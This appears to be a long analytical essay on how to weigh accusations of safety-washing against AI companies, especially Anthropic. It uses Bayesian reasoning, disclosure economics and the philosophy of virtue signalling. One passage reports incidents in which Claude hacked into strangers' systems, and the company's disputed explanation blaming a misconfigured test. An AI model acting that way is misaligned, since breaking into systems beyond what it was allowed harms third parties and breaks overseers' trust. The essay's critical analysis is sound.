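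Barak's employer, OpenAI, had itself released models before their safety reports were ready, as had Google. But publishing a report late is a smaller failure than not publishing one. Readers also didn't have to trust Marks or Barak, because they could see for themselves that xAI hadn't published a report.

Rivals are less likely to mention failings they share. That same summer, the Future of Life Institute assessed the major AI companies and found that none of them had a robust strategy for managing the risks of its systems. A researcher at one of those companies has little to gain from repeating that finding. Someone who learned about AI safety only from companies' complaints about each other would hear almost nothing about the weaknesses they share.

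### How much to discount a rival

A competitor's accusation, made without evidence, should change a reader's mind only slightly, because making it is good for the competitor's business whether or not it is true. Suppose a reader thinks a safeguard is equally likely to work or to be a sham. Suppose also that a rival would call it a sham 90% of the time if it was one and 60% of the time if it worked. The accusation should then raise the reader's probability of a sham from 50% to only 60%, which is 0.9 divided by the sum of 0.9 and 0.6.

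The rival might instead describe a test that others can repeat. It might do this half the time if the safeguard was a sham, but only one time in twenty if the safeguard worked, because someone would repeat the test and embarrass the rival. The same calculation then gives a 91% chance that the safeguard was a sham. These numbers are invented, and a reader who thinks rivals are more honest or more reckless can change them. The strength of the evidence depends on how much less often the rival would make the same charge if it were false.

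Marks's charge did best by this measure because he named a missing document that anyone could look for, and once somebody has looked, it no longer matters who he works for. Amodei's memo is a mixed case. Readers can judge his argument about what a model can't know and compare his worry about the human-control policy with the published contract, but they should ignore the percentages. Altman's remark about a bomb shelter should have moved readers very little, because he didn't name a test, a false statement or an omission.

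Even if we discount what AI companies say about their rivals, we shouldn't ignore it, because rivals can sometimes run checks that outsiders can't. Two days after Anthropic's announcement, anyone could download the old versions of OpenBSD and FFmpeg that still contained the flaws, and OpenAI was close to releasing a model nearly as capable as Mythos. OpenAI could have had that model search the same code and published what it found, how long it took and how much help it needed. A similar result would have been good evidence that Anthropic was overstating its lead, but it would also have meant that two companies had built a model with such dangerous capabilities.

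## Safety advocates who accuse a company that sells itself as safe

Unlike OpenAI, most safety advocates have nothing to sell. They accept that advanced AI could be catastrophic, so it is hard to dismiss their criticism as an excuse for ignoring the danger. They complain that Anthropic doesn't act as if it believes its own warnings.

On 18 November 2026 a coalition of scientists, lawyers, writers and technology executives published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The statement says that Anthropic is rushing to be the first to build self-improving AI, even though the company itself warns that people could lose control of such AI or that it could give a few people too much power. It accuses the company of using "safety branding" to court investors, employees and the public while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for self-serving regulation". It concludes that Anthropic is "not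 a safe AI company" and that people must reject its attempt to amass power.

Anthropic's shares began trading the next day. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the company raised more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, in the largest initial public offering ever. About 430 people had signed by that evening, according to *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart* (Frank, 2026), and more than 1,000 had signed by 24 November.

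The Center for AI Safety, the group behind the 2023 statement on extinction, led the effort. Its press release, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), understates that role, saying that the Center "joined a rare coalition". The understatement is slightly awkward in a complaint about another organization's branding, although the Center's newsletter was open about its role within a week. The Center's director, Dan Hendrycks, has advised xAI, which competes with Anthropic. These points don't matter much for charges that outsiders can check.

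### Racing to build what it warns about

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems building better AI systems. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘Not a safe AI company’* the Center's fuller version of the charge, that Anthropic warns about this process while pitching it to investors as a core advantage.

In October, Nathan Calvin of Encode, who had criticised Anthropic's draft federal bill, compiled much of the evidence that the company is racing. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces his list, which includes a team designing Anthropic's own chips, deals for $500 billion worth of computing power, heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, and a figure of 26% for the share of AI development tasks that Claude now "leads". Calvin also quotes Anthropic's comment that "you can't do safety from second place".

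Amodei replied to Calvin publicly and at length. He called the chips, the computing deals and the research spending ordinary business, and said they came before the company's call for the industry to pace itself. The timing is a weak defense, because a company that signs deals for $500 billion of computing power will be using it for years. His argument about strategy is better. Anthropic wants a "race to the top", in which it shows that a company can build AI responsibly and competitors feel pressure to match it. Amodei says he has learned repeatedly that this works far better when the company setting the example is at the frontier.

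Anthropic admits that it is trying to stay in front, and the dispute is over whether that makes anyone safer. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a long critique on the forum LessWrong, CA23 (2026) guesses from the company's behaviour that it plans to race to the most capable AI it thinks it can control, pause and use its lead to make AI safe, and then let AI improve itself from there. Finally, it would gamble on a "pivotal act", forum jargon for one drastic step that ends the danger from everybody else's AI.

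The plan requires Anthropic to be far enough ahead of its competitors to have time for research that nobody has managed to finish in years. CA23 expects Anthropic's lead to be less than a month. If that estimate is right, racing mainly brings the dangerous moment closer. CA23 also lists points in the plan's favour, including that few other groups have a fully worked-out plan, that commercial success helps a company influence policy, and that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices.

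Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and a signatory of the statement, makes a narrower complaint in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, posted under the forum name So8res (2026). Soares does not claim to know whether it is moral to build a technology that threatens everyone's life because you think you can do it more safely than the competition, but argues that anyone who does so has an even greater duty to "change the circumstances" that supposedly force them to race. The post describes a September television interview in which Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. Amodei turned to the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, and insisted that Coxon hadn't mainly been worried about Anthropic. Coxon denied this almost immediately.

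Soares has a point about the interview. If Anthropic is racing only because it can't stop the others, its chief executive should be eager to tell a television audience how dangerous the race is. But Amodei had called for a slowdown that same month, so he wasn't hiding the subject. The statement's first charge accurately describes what Anthropic does but omits the company's explanation, which readers need to judge whether the behaviour is reckless or the least bad option.

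### What the scaling policy promised

The charge about weakened pledges mostly concerns Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which it first published in 2023. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. More capable models needed stronger safeguards, and Anthropic pledged not to release models above certain capability levels until it had those safeguards in place.

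Two promises gave the policy much of its force. Anthropic said it would "manage our plans and finances to support a pause in model training" if necessary. It also promised to write the tests for each level before it first trained models at the level below. That order matters because a company that hasn't decided what counts as too dangerous may not notice when its models reach that point.

In a late 2025 forum post, Mikhail Samin, who runs the AI Governance and Safety Institute and later signed the statement, collected several changes to the policy. The last row of the table gives Calvin's description of the February 2026 change.

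| When | What Anthropic changed | What this let it do |
|---|---|---|
| After October 2023 | Removed the promise to plan and budget for a pause | Commit its money without allowing for a stop |
| October 2024 | Removed the promise to define the next level's tests in advance | Train models at one level before deciding how to recognise the next |
| May 2025, a week before releasing Claude Opus 4 | Stopped requiring protection against theft by employees with any access to systems that process the model's weights (its learned numbers) | Meet the required security level with less protection against its own staff |
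| February 2026 | Dropped unilateral commitments to slow or stop when it can't give enough assurance about risk | Keep going without that assurance |

The word "unilateral" in the last row matters because under the old policy Anthropic was supposed to stop even if nobody else did. In March 2024 Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, described the company's strategy as writing commitments that kept it from contributing to catastrophic risk, then scaling up only within them. People who joined Anthropic on that understanding now work under a different policy.

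The statement is therefore right that Anthropic weakened its pledges, but only partly right that the company did so "quietly". According to Samin, Anthropic never announced that it had removed the promise to plan for a pause. It acknowledged the October 2024 change only later, in a list of revisions that attributed it to the wrong version. But the February change made the news straight away, in articles such as AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*.

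Amodei defends the new policy as necessary for flexibility. The problem he describes predates 2026. In 2024 Anthropic told California's legislature that applying the policy to a first product launch had "uncovered many ambiguities". But a company can fix an ambiguous rule by writing a clearer one. The purpose of a promise to stop is also to take away flexibility, so this defence more or less concedes the charge.

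A better argument for the change follows from Amodei's strategy. If Anthropic stopped alone, less careful companies would take its customers and influence, and the world might be no safer. That could well be true, but it was just as foreseeable in 2023, when Anthropic also had competitors and was receiving praise for the promise. Anyone who gave the company credit for being willing to stop should now withdraw it. They can do so without deciding whether Anthropic meant the promise at the time.

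Anthropic still cites its scaling policy as evidence of caution. When Coxon left in September and accused the company of "gambling with our lives", a spokesperson replied that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry". City AM's *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that the company pointed to its tests for dangerous capabilities and to the policy, which the article says sets out when to slow development or strengthen safeguards. A reader could easily have missed that Anthropic had, seven months earlier, dropped its promise to stop unilaterally.

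### Safety as a selling point

A company can fairly use safety to attract investors and staff if its product is as safe as it says, just as a hospital can fairly advertise a low infection rate. The advertising is safety-washing only if it misleads people.

The clearest evidence that it sometimes does is a letter Anthropic sent to Congress after incidents in which Claude had hacked into strangers' systems. Calvin's list quotes the company as saying that these were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" rather than as evidence that the model had bad goals. Anthropic later walked this back. The explanation was convenient because investors and legislators would worry less about a badly set-up test than about a model with bad goals. Amodei has agreed that the company could have handled the letter better.

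What early investors heard is harder to establish. Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder who invested in Anthropic at the start, came away from conversations with Amodei believing that the company had committed not to advance the frontier of AI. The pseudonymous writer Gwern had a similar impression after talking to Amodei in October 2022, that Anthropic would build powerful models for research but release only "second-best" ones. In March 2024 the company released Claude 3 Opus and said that the model pushed the boundaries of what AI could do. Some employees have since replied that not advancing the frontier was never an explicit commitment, only roughly what the company was trying to do at the time.

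Nobody has produced a written promise, so Amodei may have been misunderstood or changed his mind. But two people paying close attention heard nearly the same thing, and it was something they wanted to hear. Even on the most charitable reading, Anthropic benefited from an impression it did not correct.

Amodei responds to these criticisms by listing things that helped safety and cost Anthropic money, including strict filters on biology questions, the delayed release of Mythos, the dispute with the Department of Defense, a refusal to sell to companies based in China, and a gift of 5% of Anthropic's stock to a public benefit fund. Mowshowitz agrees that these came at substantial cost. They make it hard to believe that Anthropic's safety work is only advertising, but they don't answer the complaint about the letter to Congress, because a company can do good things at its own expense and still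 describe an embarrassing incident too favorably.

Another problem with the statement's conclusion is that "not a safe AI company" can mean two things. It could mean that Anthropic is more dangerous than OpenAI or xAI, or that no company building this technology, including Anthropic, is safe enough. Safety advocates nearly always mean the second. Samin says other AI companies behaved much worse over California's SB 1047, and CA23 thinks Anthropic's models are obviously better behaved than OpenAI's. An investor or job applicant who read the statement as a ranking would misunderstand many of its signers.

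In *Anthropic delenda est* (roughly, "Anthropic must be destroyed"), Holly Elmore, the founder of PauseAI US and another signatory, explains why she singles out the better-behaved company. She calls Anthropic perhaps not the most evil AI company but "the most insidious". In her view, all these companies do harm by trying to build superintelligence, and Anthropic does further harm by persuading people that somebody can build it safely. She calls this "safety washing". Because she objects to Anthropic's effect on what people believe, her charge would stand even if every safeguard at the company worked as advertised. But it depends on her premise that nobody knows how to make superintelligence safe. Someone who thinks Anthropic might well succeed would say it is only telling people about a real possibility.

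### One text, several reasons to sign

Constantin notes that the signatories include safety researchers, open-source advocates, AI ethicists and accelerationists, groups that rarely agree about AI. Soares and Elmore want to stop the development of superintelligence. Guillaume Verdon founded the accelerationist movement e/acc under the name Beff Jezos. Émile P. Torres campaigns against the ideas about humanity's long-term future that motivate much existential-risk work. Steven Pinker dismissed fears of runaway AI in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. Mary Rasenberger runs the Authors Guild, whose members object to AI companies training on their books.

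The statement doesn't give each signer's reasons, but its wording suggests how they could all sign it. It contains no call for a law, a pause or a change at Anthropic. Verdon wouldn't have signed a demand to stop training, and Soares wouldn't have signed one for fewer rules.

The phrase "self-serving regulation" is especially ambiguous because accelerationists and safety advocates understand it as nearly opposite accusations. To an accelerationist it means strict rules that keep rivals out, and to a safety advocate it means weak rules that leave Anthropic alone. Anthropic's record on the state bills and on its leaked draft fits the second meaning much better, and Hashim described the draft as business interests "winning out over its purported safety concerns". A reader who takes the phrase as confirmation of what David Sacks said about regulatory capture would be mistaken.

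Agreement between opponents is normally good evidence, for the same reason that a court gives weight to matching testimony from two witnesses who hate each other. Suppose that each of three camps would endorse a charge 80% of the time if it was true and 50% of the time if it was false. Starting from even odds, one camp's endorsement raises the probability that the charge is true to 62%. If the three camps decide independently, endorsements from all three raise it to 80%.

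That calculation only works if the camps are making the same claim. If one camp signs to say that Anthropic wants too much regulation and another signs to say that it wants too little, their signatures partly cancel out. The camps also weren't independent, since they all signed a finished text. And few signatories have special knowledge of the company. Three winners of the Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics, have signed, but they can't know much more about Anthropic's internal security than a careful newspaper reader does.

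The signatories do seem to share a distrust of Anthropic's power. Hendrycks said that they all see a danger in any company that "convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good". The range of signatories is decent evidence that people of different ideologies share this worry. It adds almost no support to the specific charges, which have to be judged by documents that were public before anybody signed.

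### Sincere, but biased in its own favour

Hendrycks's phrase about a company that "convinces itself" also applies to the most useful part of an earlier argument among safety advocates. In a late 2025 post, Samin called Anthropic untrustworthy and urged its staff to demand better governance or consider giving up work on more capable models. The post covered the company's lobbying, investors and agreements with departing staff, as well as the changes to the scaling policy and the dispute about the frontier.

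One of Samin's better points concerns a promise from March 2023. Anthropic wrote that AI might turn out to be extremely hard to control, and that the company should "always act under the assumption" that it was until there was sufficient evidence otherwise. If AI did prove that hard to control, Anthropic's job would be to sound the alarm. Yet in July 2025 Amodei said he saw "absolutely no evidence" for the claim that Anthropic would have no way to control the technology. These statements don't strictly contradict each other, because people can take precautions against a danger before there is evidence for it. But Samin could find no account of what evidence would convince the company's leaders, or what they would do then.

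According to one commenter's summary of the post, either the leaders are still pursuing the mission and their internal explanations for each incident are true, or they have stopped pursuing it and use those explanations to keep the staff on board. Samin rejected this summary, and so did a second commenter, who found it extremely implausible that Anthropic's leaders were running a coordinated deception. The company employs many people who left OpenAI in protest at that sort of behaviour, and they would be especially unlikely to accept it.

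The second commenter thought it far more likely that the leaders mean well and fail in ordinary ways. They may come to believe whatever suits the company, or report events selectively without feeling that they are deceiving anyone. Some staff care less about the mission, and nobody checks their work. Things also get dropped in a big organisation without any one person being at fault. Samin said this was closer to the post's intended meaning.

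This explanation fits the record better than fraud does. It accounts for both the letter to Congress and the expensive decisions on Amodei's list, which a purely cynical company would have avoided. It also means the problem is harder to fix, because a leaked memo can expose a lie, but a company that has talked itself into something will give sincere reasons even in its internal memos.

Samin argued that the leaders' changes of mind showed a persistent bias. If they were simply learning more about AI, some changes should make the company stricter and others more permissive, but in Samin's account nearly all of them moved it towards behaving like its competitors. This is a good test, but Samin didn't apply it fairly, because he was collecting examples of bad behaviour and would naturally find changes for the worse. Growing competition could also push honest people steadily in one direction.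 In a fairer test, people who don't know the dates would rate how strict each version of the scaling policy since 2023 is.

Other forum members disliked the form of the accusation. One complained that "untrustworthy" is too vague to check unless the accuser says whether the standard is other AI labs, companies in general, or something else. Another wanted fewer, better-supported claims, so that everyone could agree that Anthropic had broken a particular rule, and thought that a long list mostly spread distrust. Samin offered to correct anything unfair. The critics were right about the form, and the MisAnthropic Statement has the same fault to a greater degree, since it packs several years of disputes into three sentences without a date or a document.

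Mowshowitz reaches a mixed verdict that many of these people could probably accept. He calls Anthropic "a frustrating company" that sometimes takes bold stands that require substantial sacrifice and sometimes deeply disappoints him. In his view, it can be the best available company and still be "insufficient to meet the moment". He thinks whether it is sufficient depends on how hard it is to make AI safe. If that mainly takes competence and people who care, Anthropic could plausibly manage it after fixing some sloppy operations, but if it is much harder, the outlook is grim whoever is in charge.

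This is more useful than a ruling on the company's honesty because it explains why well-informed people can disagree about the same record. Two engineers may accept every fact in Samin's post, and one may take a job at Anthropic while the other pickets the building, because they differ on how hard they expect the technical work to be.

### What an accusation costs a safety group

Some of Anthropic's past severance agreements barred departing staff from disparaging the company and from revealing that they had agreed not to. OpenAI faced a scandal over similar agreements in May 2024, but Anthropic did not address its own until that July, after Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, said publicly that they existed.

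Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's co-founders, replied that the company had recently been removing such terms and wouldn't enforce them against anyone who raised safety concerns. He also expressed regret that some agreements had been "unclear" about whether people could mention them. Habryka objected that those he had seen were perfectly clear, and Neel Nanda, a former employee, confirmed that his had explicitly forbidden him to mention the agreement. While those terms applied, outsiders could see that former staff rarely criticised Anthropic, but not how much of that silence reflected approval.

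Many safety groups have reasons to be careful about criticising Anthropic, even though they don't sign severance agreements. They may want early access to its models, joint research projects, donations from its newly rich employees, or jobs there for their own researchers. Samin kept most sources for unpublished information anonymous to protect them. Samin also claims in the post that Anthropic's opposition to SB 1047 made some allied organisations less willing to spend resources supporting the bill. This is hard to check because it rests on Samin's account of what other groups were thinking.

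Some evidence points the other way. Amodei thanked Calvin for his scrutiny and said that something would be wrong if companies of Anthropic's size weren't harshly criticised "basically every day". Several people who work full time on AI safety signed the statement under their own names. But a small research group can't tell from a chief executive's courtesy towards one well-known critic what will happen to its next request for access.

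Signing is also much riskier for some people than for others. Pinker risks almost nothing, and an accelerationist may gain followers. A safety researcher who has friends at Anthropic and needs the company's help with their next experiment has more to lose, so their signature is better evidence of a sincerely held view. Safety groups can face similar risks, so a group's absence from the list is only weak evidence that it is satisfied with Anthropic.

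## Suspicion as a default, for and against

A small safety group may keep quiet about Anthropic for many reasons, so outsiders learn little from its silence. A company that keeps quiet about its own safety tests has fewer possible reasons. It may not have run them, it may find them costly to publish, or it may not have liked the results. Many critics therefore suspect AI companies by default and leave it to the companies to prove them wrong. Their opponents reply that people who suspect everything stop noticing evidence. The economics of disclosure gives good reason to be suspicious about what a company leaves out, but no reason to ignore what it has proved.

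### Companies that knew more than they said

In January 1954, American tobacco companies ran an advertisement in more than 400 newspapers that called people's health a responsibility "paramount to every other consideration in our business" and promised to pay for research into smoking. Over the following decades they learned far more about cancer and nicotine addiction than they admitted, and in 2006 a federal judge ruled that they had conspired to deceive the public. Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Naomi Oreskes reported in 2023 that between 63% and 83% of the warming forecasts made by scientists at the oil company Exxon from 1977 to 2003 had proved accurate. Yet the company spent years publicly stressing how uncertain climate science was.

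AI companies are in a similar position, because they test their models before anyone else can use them, and a bad result could delay a profitable launch. But the comparison works better for reassurances than for warnings, because tobacco executives denied that their product was dangerous, while several AI executives have said publicly that theirs might be. The closest match in Anthropic's record is its letter to Congress, in which it blamed Claude's hacking incidents on a misconfigured test.

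A company can also mislead people without saying anything false. Lyon and Maxwell (2011), in *Greenwash*, define greenwashing as selective disclosure, or publishing the good news about a company's record and withholding the bad. They describe a US government programme in which electricity companies volunteered to report cuts in their greenhouse gas emissions. Between 1995 and 2003, participants reported cuts even though their total emissions rose. Companies outside the programme reduced theirs. The rules let a participant report on individual projects, so it could describe a successful project accurately and leave out everything else. A critic who accused these companies of inventing the projects would probably have been wrong, and would have missed that the reports left out total emissions.

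### Why silence counts against a company

*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, a 1986 paper by the economists Milgrom and Roberts, asks when someone can make a good decision using facts from people with a stake in it. Part of the answer is a result economists call unravelling. Sanford Grossman and Milgrom had each published a version of it in 1981.

Suppose four AI companies have safeguards of quality 1, 2, 3 and 4, with 4 the best. Each company knows its own score, but customers know only that there is one company at each level. Customers pay more for better safeguards. Any company can prove its score for free, and none can fake the proof. If no company publishes its score, customers will treat each one as a 2.5, the average. Companies 3 and 4 are better than that, so they publish, and the average of the silent companies falls to 1.5.

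| Companies still silent | Fair estimate of a silent company | Who gains by publishing |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 and 4 | 2.5 | 3 and 4 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | Nobody |

At the end company 1 is still silent, but customers know its score anyway, because every other company had a reason to speak.

Customers can reach the same point in one step by assuming the worst. If they treat any silent company as a 1 from the start, companies 2, 3 and 4 all do better by publishing. Assuming the worst also works against vague claims. Company 3 could truthfully say its safeguards score "at least 2", but suspicious customers would treat that as exactly 2, so the company would rather say 3. Likewise, an AI developer that says its model resisted "most" attacks should expect people to assume it resisted barely more than half.

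This is the best argument for suspicion as a default, but it depends on customers rewarding proof. When company 3 proves that it is a 3, they have to pay it what a 3 is worth. If they still treated it as a 1, it would gain nothing by publishing, and even the smallest expense would deter it. The customers in this argument are as suspicious as possible about what they haven't seen, but they fully accept what they have verified. A reflexive cynic is just as suspicious but rejects the proof too, so companies have no reason to provide any.

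The unravelling argument applies only to evidence that outsiders can check. It gives no reason to believe a company's summary of tests that nobody else can inspect or repeat.

### Innocent reasons for silence

Disclosure usually has drawbacks for a company. Suppose that proving its score lowers a company's payoff by 1.2, in the same units as quality. Company 2 would gain only 1 by proving that its score is 2 rather than 1, so it stays silent, while companies 3 and 4 still publish. Customers who assume the worst about silent companies then underrate company 2. In AI, disclosure can help attackers, which was Anthropic's reason for withholding the details of software flaws that developers had not yet fixed. In Lyon and Maxwell's own model, activists also punish companies for selective disclosure.

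Lyon and Maxwell note that unravelling can also fail when outsiders can't tell whether a company has the information at all. Suppose there are now eight companies, two at each level, and only one of each pair has tested its safeguards. The four untested companies have nothing to publish. The tested companies at levels 3 and 4 publish, but those at levels 1 and 2 can stay silent and be taken for untested. The six silent companies average 13 divided by 6, or about 2.2, so a tested company at level 2 is slightly better off keeping quiet. Customers who treat every silent company as a 1 are wrong about four of the six.

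In the quarrel over Grok 4, outsiders couldn't be sure that xAI had any results to hide until Dan Hendrycks said that the company had tested the model. He meant this as a defence, but it ruled out the most innocent explanation for xAI's silence, which was that it had no results to report. A company that releases a powerful model without testing it deserves criticism too. Critics could make bad results much harder to hide by asking companies to list every safety test they have run, even when they can't publish the results. A company with a bad result would then have to list the test or lie about it.

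The audience also needs to know what to ask for. Milgrom and Roberts found that a sophisticated decision maker who knows which facts are relevant and understands the other side's interests may be able to rely on a single interested party. For someone without that knowledge, competition between interested parties is not generally enough. In AI, even experts disagree about which facts are relevant. A company could look open by publishing every score on a safety benchmark that mostly tracks general capability, a problem Ren and colleagues identified.

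Most people seem to trust silence too much. In laboratory experiments, Jin (2015) gave one player information and let them choose whether to show it to another. Senders showed good news and hid worse news, and they predicted fairly accurately how receivers would respond. Without repeated feedback, receivers weren't sceptical enough about what they hadn't been shown. Voters and legislators seldom get quick feedback about AI safety, so they may well make the same mistake. This supports being more suspicious of omissions than most people are, and it fits Pippa Norris's warning about trusting too much.

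### Ethics-washing and ethics-bashing

In *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, the legal scholar Elettra Bietti (2020) accepts that companies increasingly use talk of ethics as cover, often to avoid regulation. But she thinks condemning this has encouraged critics of technology companies to belittle ethics itself, which she calls "ethics bashing". She describes three misunderstandings behind it. Critics treat moral philosophy as a communications strategy that hides bad behaviour. They set it against political representation and organising, as if people had to choose between them. And they dismiss it as ivory-tower theorising about problems that need practical solutions.

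Bietti thinks the companies and these critics both treat ethics as an instrument, such as an ethics board or a self-regulation scheme. She sees it as inquiry into what people should do, which can include asking whether a company should have an ethics board at all. Her view applies well to safety. Hashim's criticism of Anthropic's leaked draft bill was useful because he went through its clauses and had a view of what a good safety law would contain. Somebody who thought "AI safety" was only a marketing phrase would have had no reason to compare the bill with a good law.

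Bietti's argument defends moral philosophy, though, much more than it defends companies. A person can take moral philosophy very seriously and still expect every corporate ethics board to be useless. Bietti gives critics a reason to examine a board's work before calling the board useless, but no reason to expect it to be useful.

Critics may also benefit from making accusations. Harcourt (2026), in *Ethics-washing and Us-washing*, argues that people can easily use criticism of AI to obscure their own responsibility for the values and behaviour of AI systems. A user might complain, for example, that a chatbot flatters everyone, when users have for years given flattering answers the highest ratings. The complaint may be correct even if it obscures the users' share of responsibility.

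### The dispute over virtue signalling

Philosophers have argued at length about a similar accusation, that of virtue signalling, which means making moral statements in order to look good. The philosopher Neil Levy cites the journalist Piers Morgan, who called the actress Jameela Jamil a "pathetic virtue-signalling twerp", and the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank that has applied the term to climate activists. Levy treats the accusation as a charge of hypocrisy: the accused person claims to be deeply concerned about a moral issue but supposedly cares more about something else. A charge of safety-washing that alleges bad motives makes much the same accusation against a company.

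Tosi and Warmke's *Moral Grandstanding* (2016) makes the fullest case against such behaviour, which they call grandstanding. A speaker grandstands when she contributes to a moral discussion largely because she wants people to think her morally respectable, even if she believes everything she says. As a rough test of whether this desire is strong enough, they ask whether she would be disappointed to learn that nobody thought better of her.

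Tosi and Warmke worry that grandstanding makes people cynical about moral talk in general, and that "naive cynicism" may make this worse. The psychologists Justin Kruger and Thomas Gilovich use that term for the tendency to expect other people to be more self-serving than they are. A small amount of real grandstanding could therefore make people suspicious of many sincere speakers. This is meant as an argument against grandstanding, but it is also a reason for accusers to doubt their first impressions. In their 2016 paper, Tosi and Warmke say it doesn't straightforwardly follow that anyone should blame grandstanders, though their later book accepts some fairly mild sanctions.

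Levy defends virtue signalling partly by arguing that listeners can learn from it. If many people confidently condemn something, a listener has some reason to think they are right, just as a lost traveller has more reason to follow confident directions than hesitant ones. Fanciullo and Hill, in *What's Wrong With Virtue Signaling?*, reply that this works only when people form their opinions independently and are trying to get at the truth. Someone who joins in because her friends have already spoken adds very little evidence. Fanciullo and Hill are right, and their point applies equally to a crowd that accuses a company of safety-washing.

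Westra offers a more practical defence in *Virtue signaling and moral progress*. Sincere campaigners propose a new standard, people who want to look good repeat it, and everybody else concludes that society now expects them to follow it. Westra's example is the campaign to make people ashamed of flying, which probably spread faster because some who joined it wanted admiration. Wanting admiration can also hold people to their word. When companies and individuals declared support for Black Lives Matter in 2020, internet users replied with the question "This you?" and evidence of their past racist behaviour.

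Amodei hopes for something similar from a "race to the top". A company might publish safety reports only to improve its image, and its rivals might copy it for the same reason, but outsiders would still get more safety reports. Westra also sees some use in doubt, writing that "a little bit of cynicism keeps virtue signalers on their toes". But reputation can discipline a company only if people think better of it when it keeps its word, and they won't if they assume that everything it does is for show.

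Westra admits that these pressures may weaken when people are polarised, because each speaker cares mainly about the opinion of their own side. They could also weaken for AI companies. A company that cares about its investors' opinion may not mind what safety researchers think, and its investors may not read the safety reports.

Accusers also need to be able to recognise the behaviour they condemn. Flowerree and Satta, in *Moral Grandstanding and the Norms of Moral Discourse*, think people usually can't. They imagine Jim, who is tired of his brother-in-law Dan's angry posts about the environment and concludes that Dan wants attention. Dan is actually upset because he has spent the day reading about the destruction of the planet. Jim knows too little about Dan's life to think of any explanation but vanity. Flowerree and Satta expect such false positives to be most common on social media and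 between opposing political groups, and many arguments about AI take place in those settings.

They propose that people should, by default, respond to a person's reasons rather than conclude that the person is grandstanding. They allow exceptions, such as when the accuser knows the speaker very well or the speaker is consistently hypocritical, but doubt that the label adds much even then. If a man who condemns adultery is cheating on his wife, the cheating matters more than whether he was showing off. Similarly, Anthropic's decision to drop the promise to stop from its scaling policy matters more than how much the company had enjoyed the praise for making it.

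Flowerree and Satta deliberately leave out politicians and preachers, whose jobs involve crafting messages. A company with a communications department belongs in that group, so outsiders owe its press releases less charity than they owe Dan. A default of charity makes much more sense for individual researchers, who post under their own names and often have no editor.

### Arguments and testimony

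The genetic fallacy is rejecting a claim because of where it came from, without asking whether it is true. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of benzene's ring structure while dozing and dreaming of a snake biting its own tail. A dream is poor evidence for a chemical structure, but chemists could test the idea, so its origin didn't matter.

Motive matters much more when listeners have to take somebody's word. Fanciullo and Hill adapt a well-known example in which two friends split a restaurant bill and disagree about whether each owes $43 or $45. They ask other people to work it out, but these helpers will get a share of the tips, so they benefit from a bigger bill. The friends should therefore give the helpers' answer less weight. But if the friends can see the bill, they can do the sum themselves, and the helpers' motive has no bearing on whether the arithmetic is right.

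The same company can make some claims that outsiders can check and others that they can't. When Anthropic said that Mythos had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, programmers could see the flaw in the old code. Anyone who dismissed the discovery because Anthropic was selling something would have committed the genetic fallacy. When Anthropic said that Fable 5's classifiers rarely intervened, outsiders couldn't see the records and had only its word. It is reasonable to discount that claim somewhat, since a company selling the model would like customers to think the interruptions are rare.

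Even if outsiders knew a speaker was sincere, they would still have reason to discount the speaker's testimony. Tosi and Warmke allow that people may want recognition without being aware of it, and money can also influence people without their knowing. A researcher who owns a lot of Anthropic stock could honestly underestimate the risk of the company's next model. Outsiders therefore need to know what a speaker stands to gain, even when they have no evidence that the speaker is lying.

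Critics also need to know which answer a biased source would prefer. If people who want a bigger restaurant bill say that each friend owes only $43, their answer deserves extra weight. An AI company's warning about its own product is harder to judge, because it can drive away customers as well as impress investors. A critic who calls the warning self-serving has to show that the company gained more from it than it lost, or at least expected to.

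The distinction between arguments and testimony is less clear in practice because checking takes time and skill. A legislator can't examine operating-system code in an afternoon, so she has to treat even a checkable claim as testimony. She should ask whether somebody with different interests has checked it. A company can also make a valid argument and leave out the considerations against it. Its motive doesn't make the argument worse, but readers can use it to judge where to look for what is missing.

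### Charges that no evidence could disprove

The philosopher Karl Popper complained that some psychological theories could explain any behaviour. A follower of Alfred Adler could say that a man who drowns a child feels inferior and needs to prove that he dares to commit a crime. The same follower could also attribute another man's fatal attempt to save the child to feelings of inferiority, saying he needed to prove that he dared to attempt a rescue. Popper thought it was a weakness that the theory could explain both so easily, because it ruled nothing out.

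Explanations of what AI companies do can have the same weakness.

| What a company does | Cynical explanation | Evidence against the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Warns that its model is dangerous | It exaggerates to advertise the model | Outside testers find that the model can do what the company fears |
| Says that its model is safe | It wants to reassure customers | Skilled outsiders try to defeat the safeguards and fail |
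| Says nothing | It is hiding bad results | It had no results, or publishing them would have helped attackers |

Each explanation is reasonable by itself, and different accusers often offer different ones. But someone who accepts all three and ignores the last column will treat both warnings and reassurances as marketing, and silence as concealment, so nothing the company does could count in its favour.

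A critic can't consistently treat everything a company might do as evidence of insincerity. Under probability theory, if one possible action makes the company look worse, at least one other has to make it look better. Suppose a critic thinks there is a 50% chance that a company is insincere, and expects 80% of insincere companies and 50% of sincere ones to warn about AI's risks. A warning should then make the critic more suspicious, but the absence of one should lower the estimated chance of insincerity to about 29%, because sincere companies are more likely to stay quiet. The critic can choose other numbers, or decide that warnings are no evidence either way, but can't count both a warning and its absence as evidence of insincerity.

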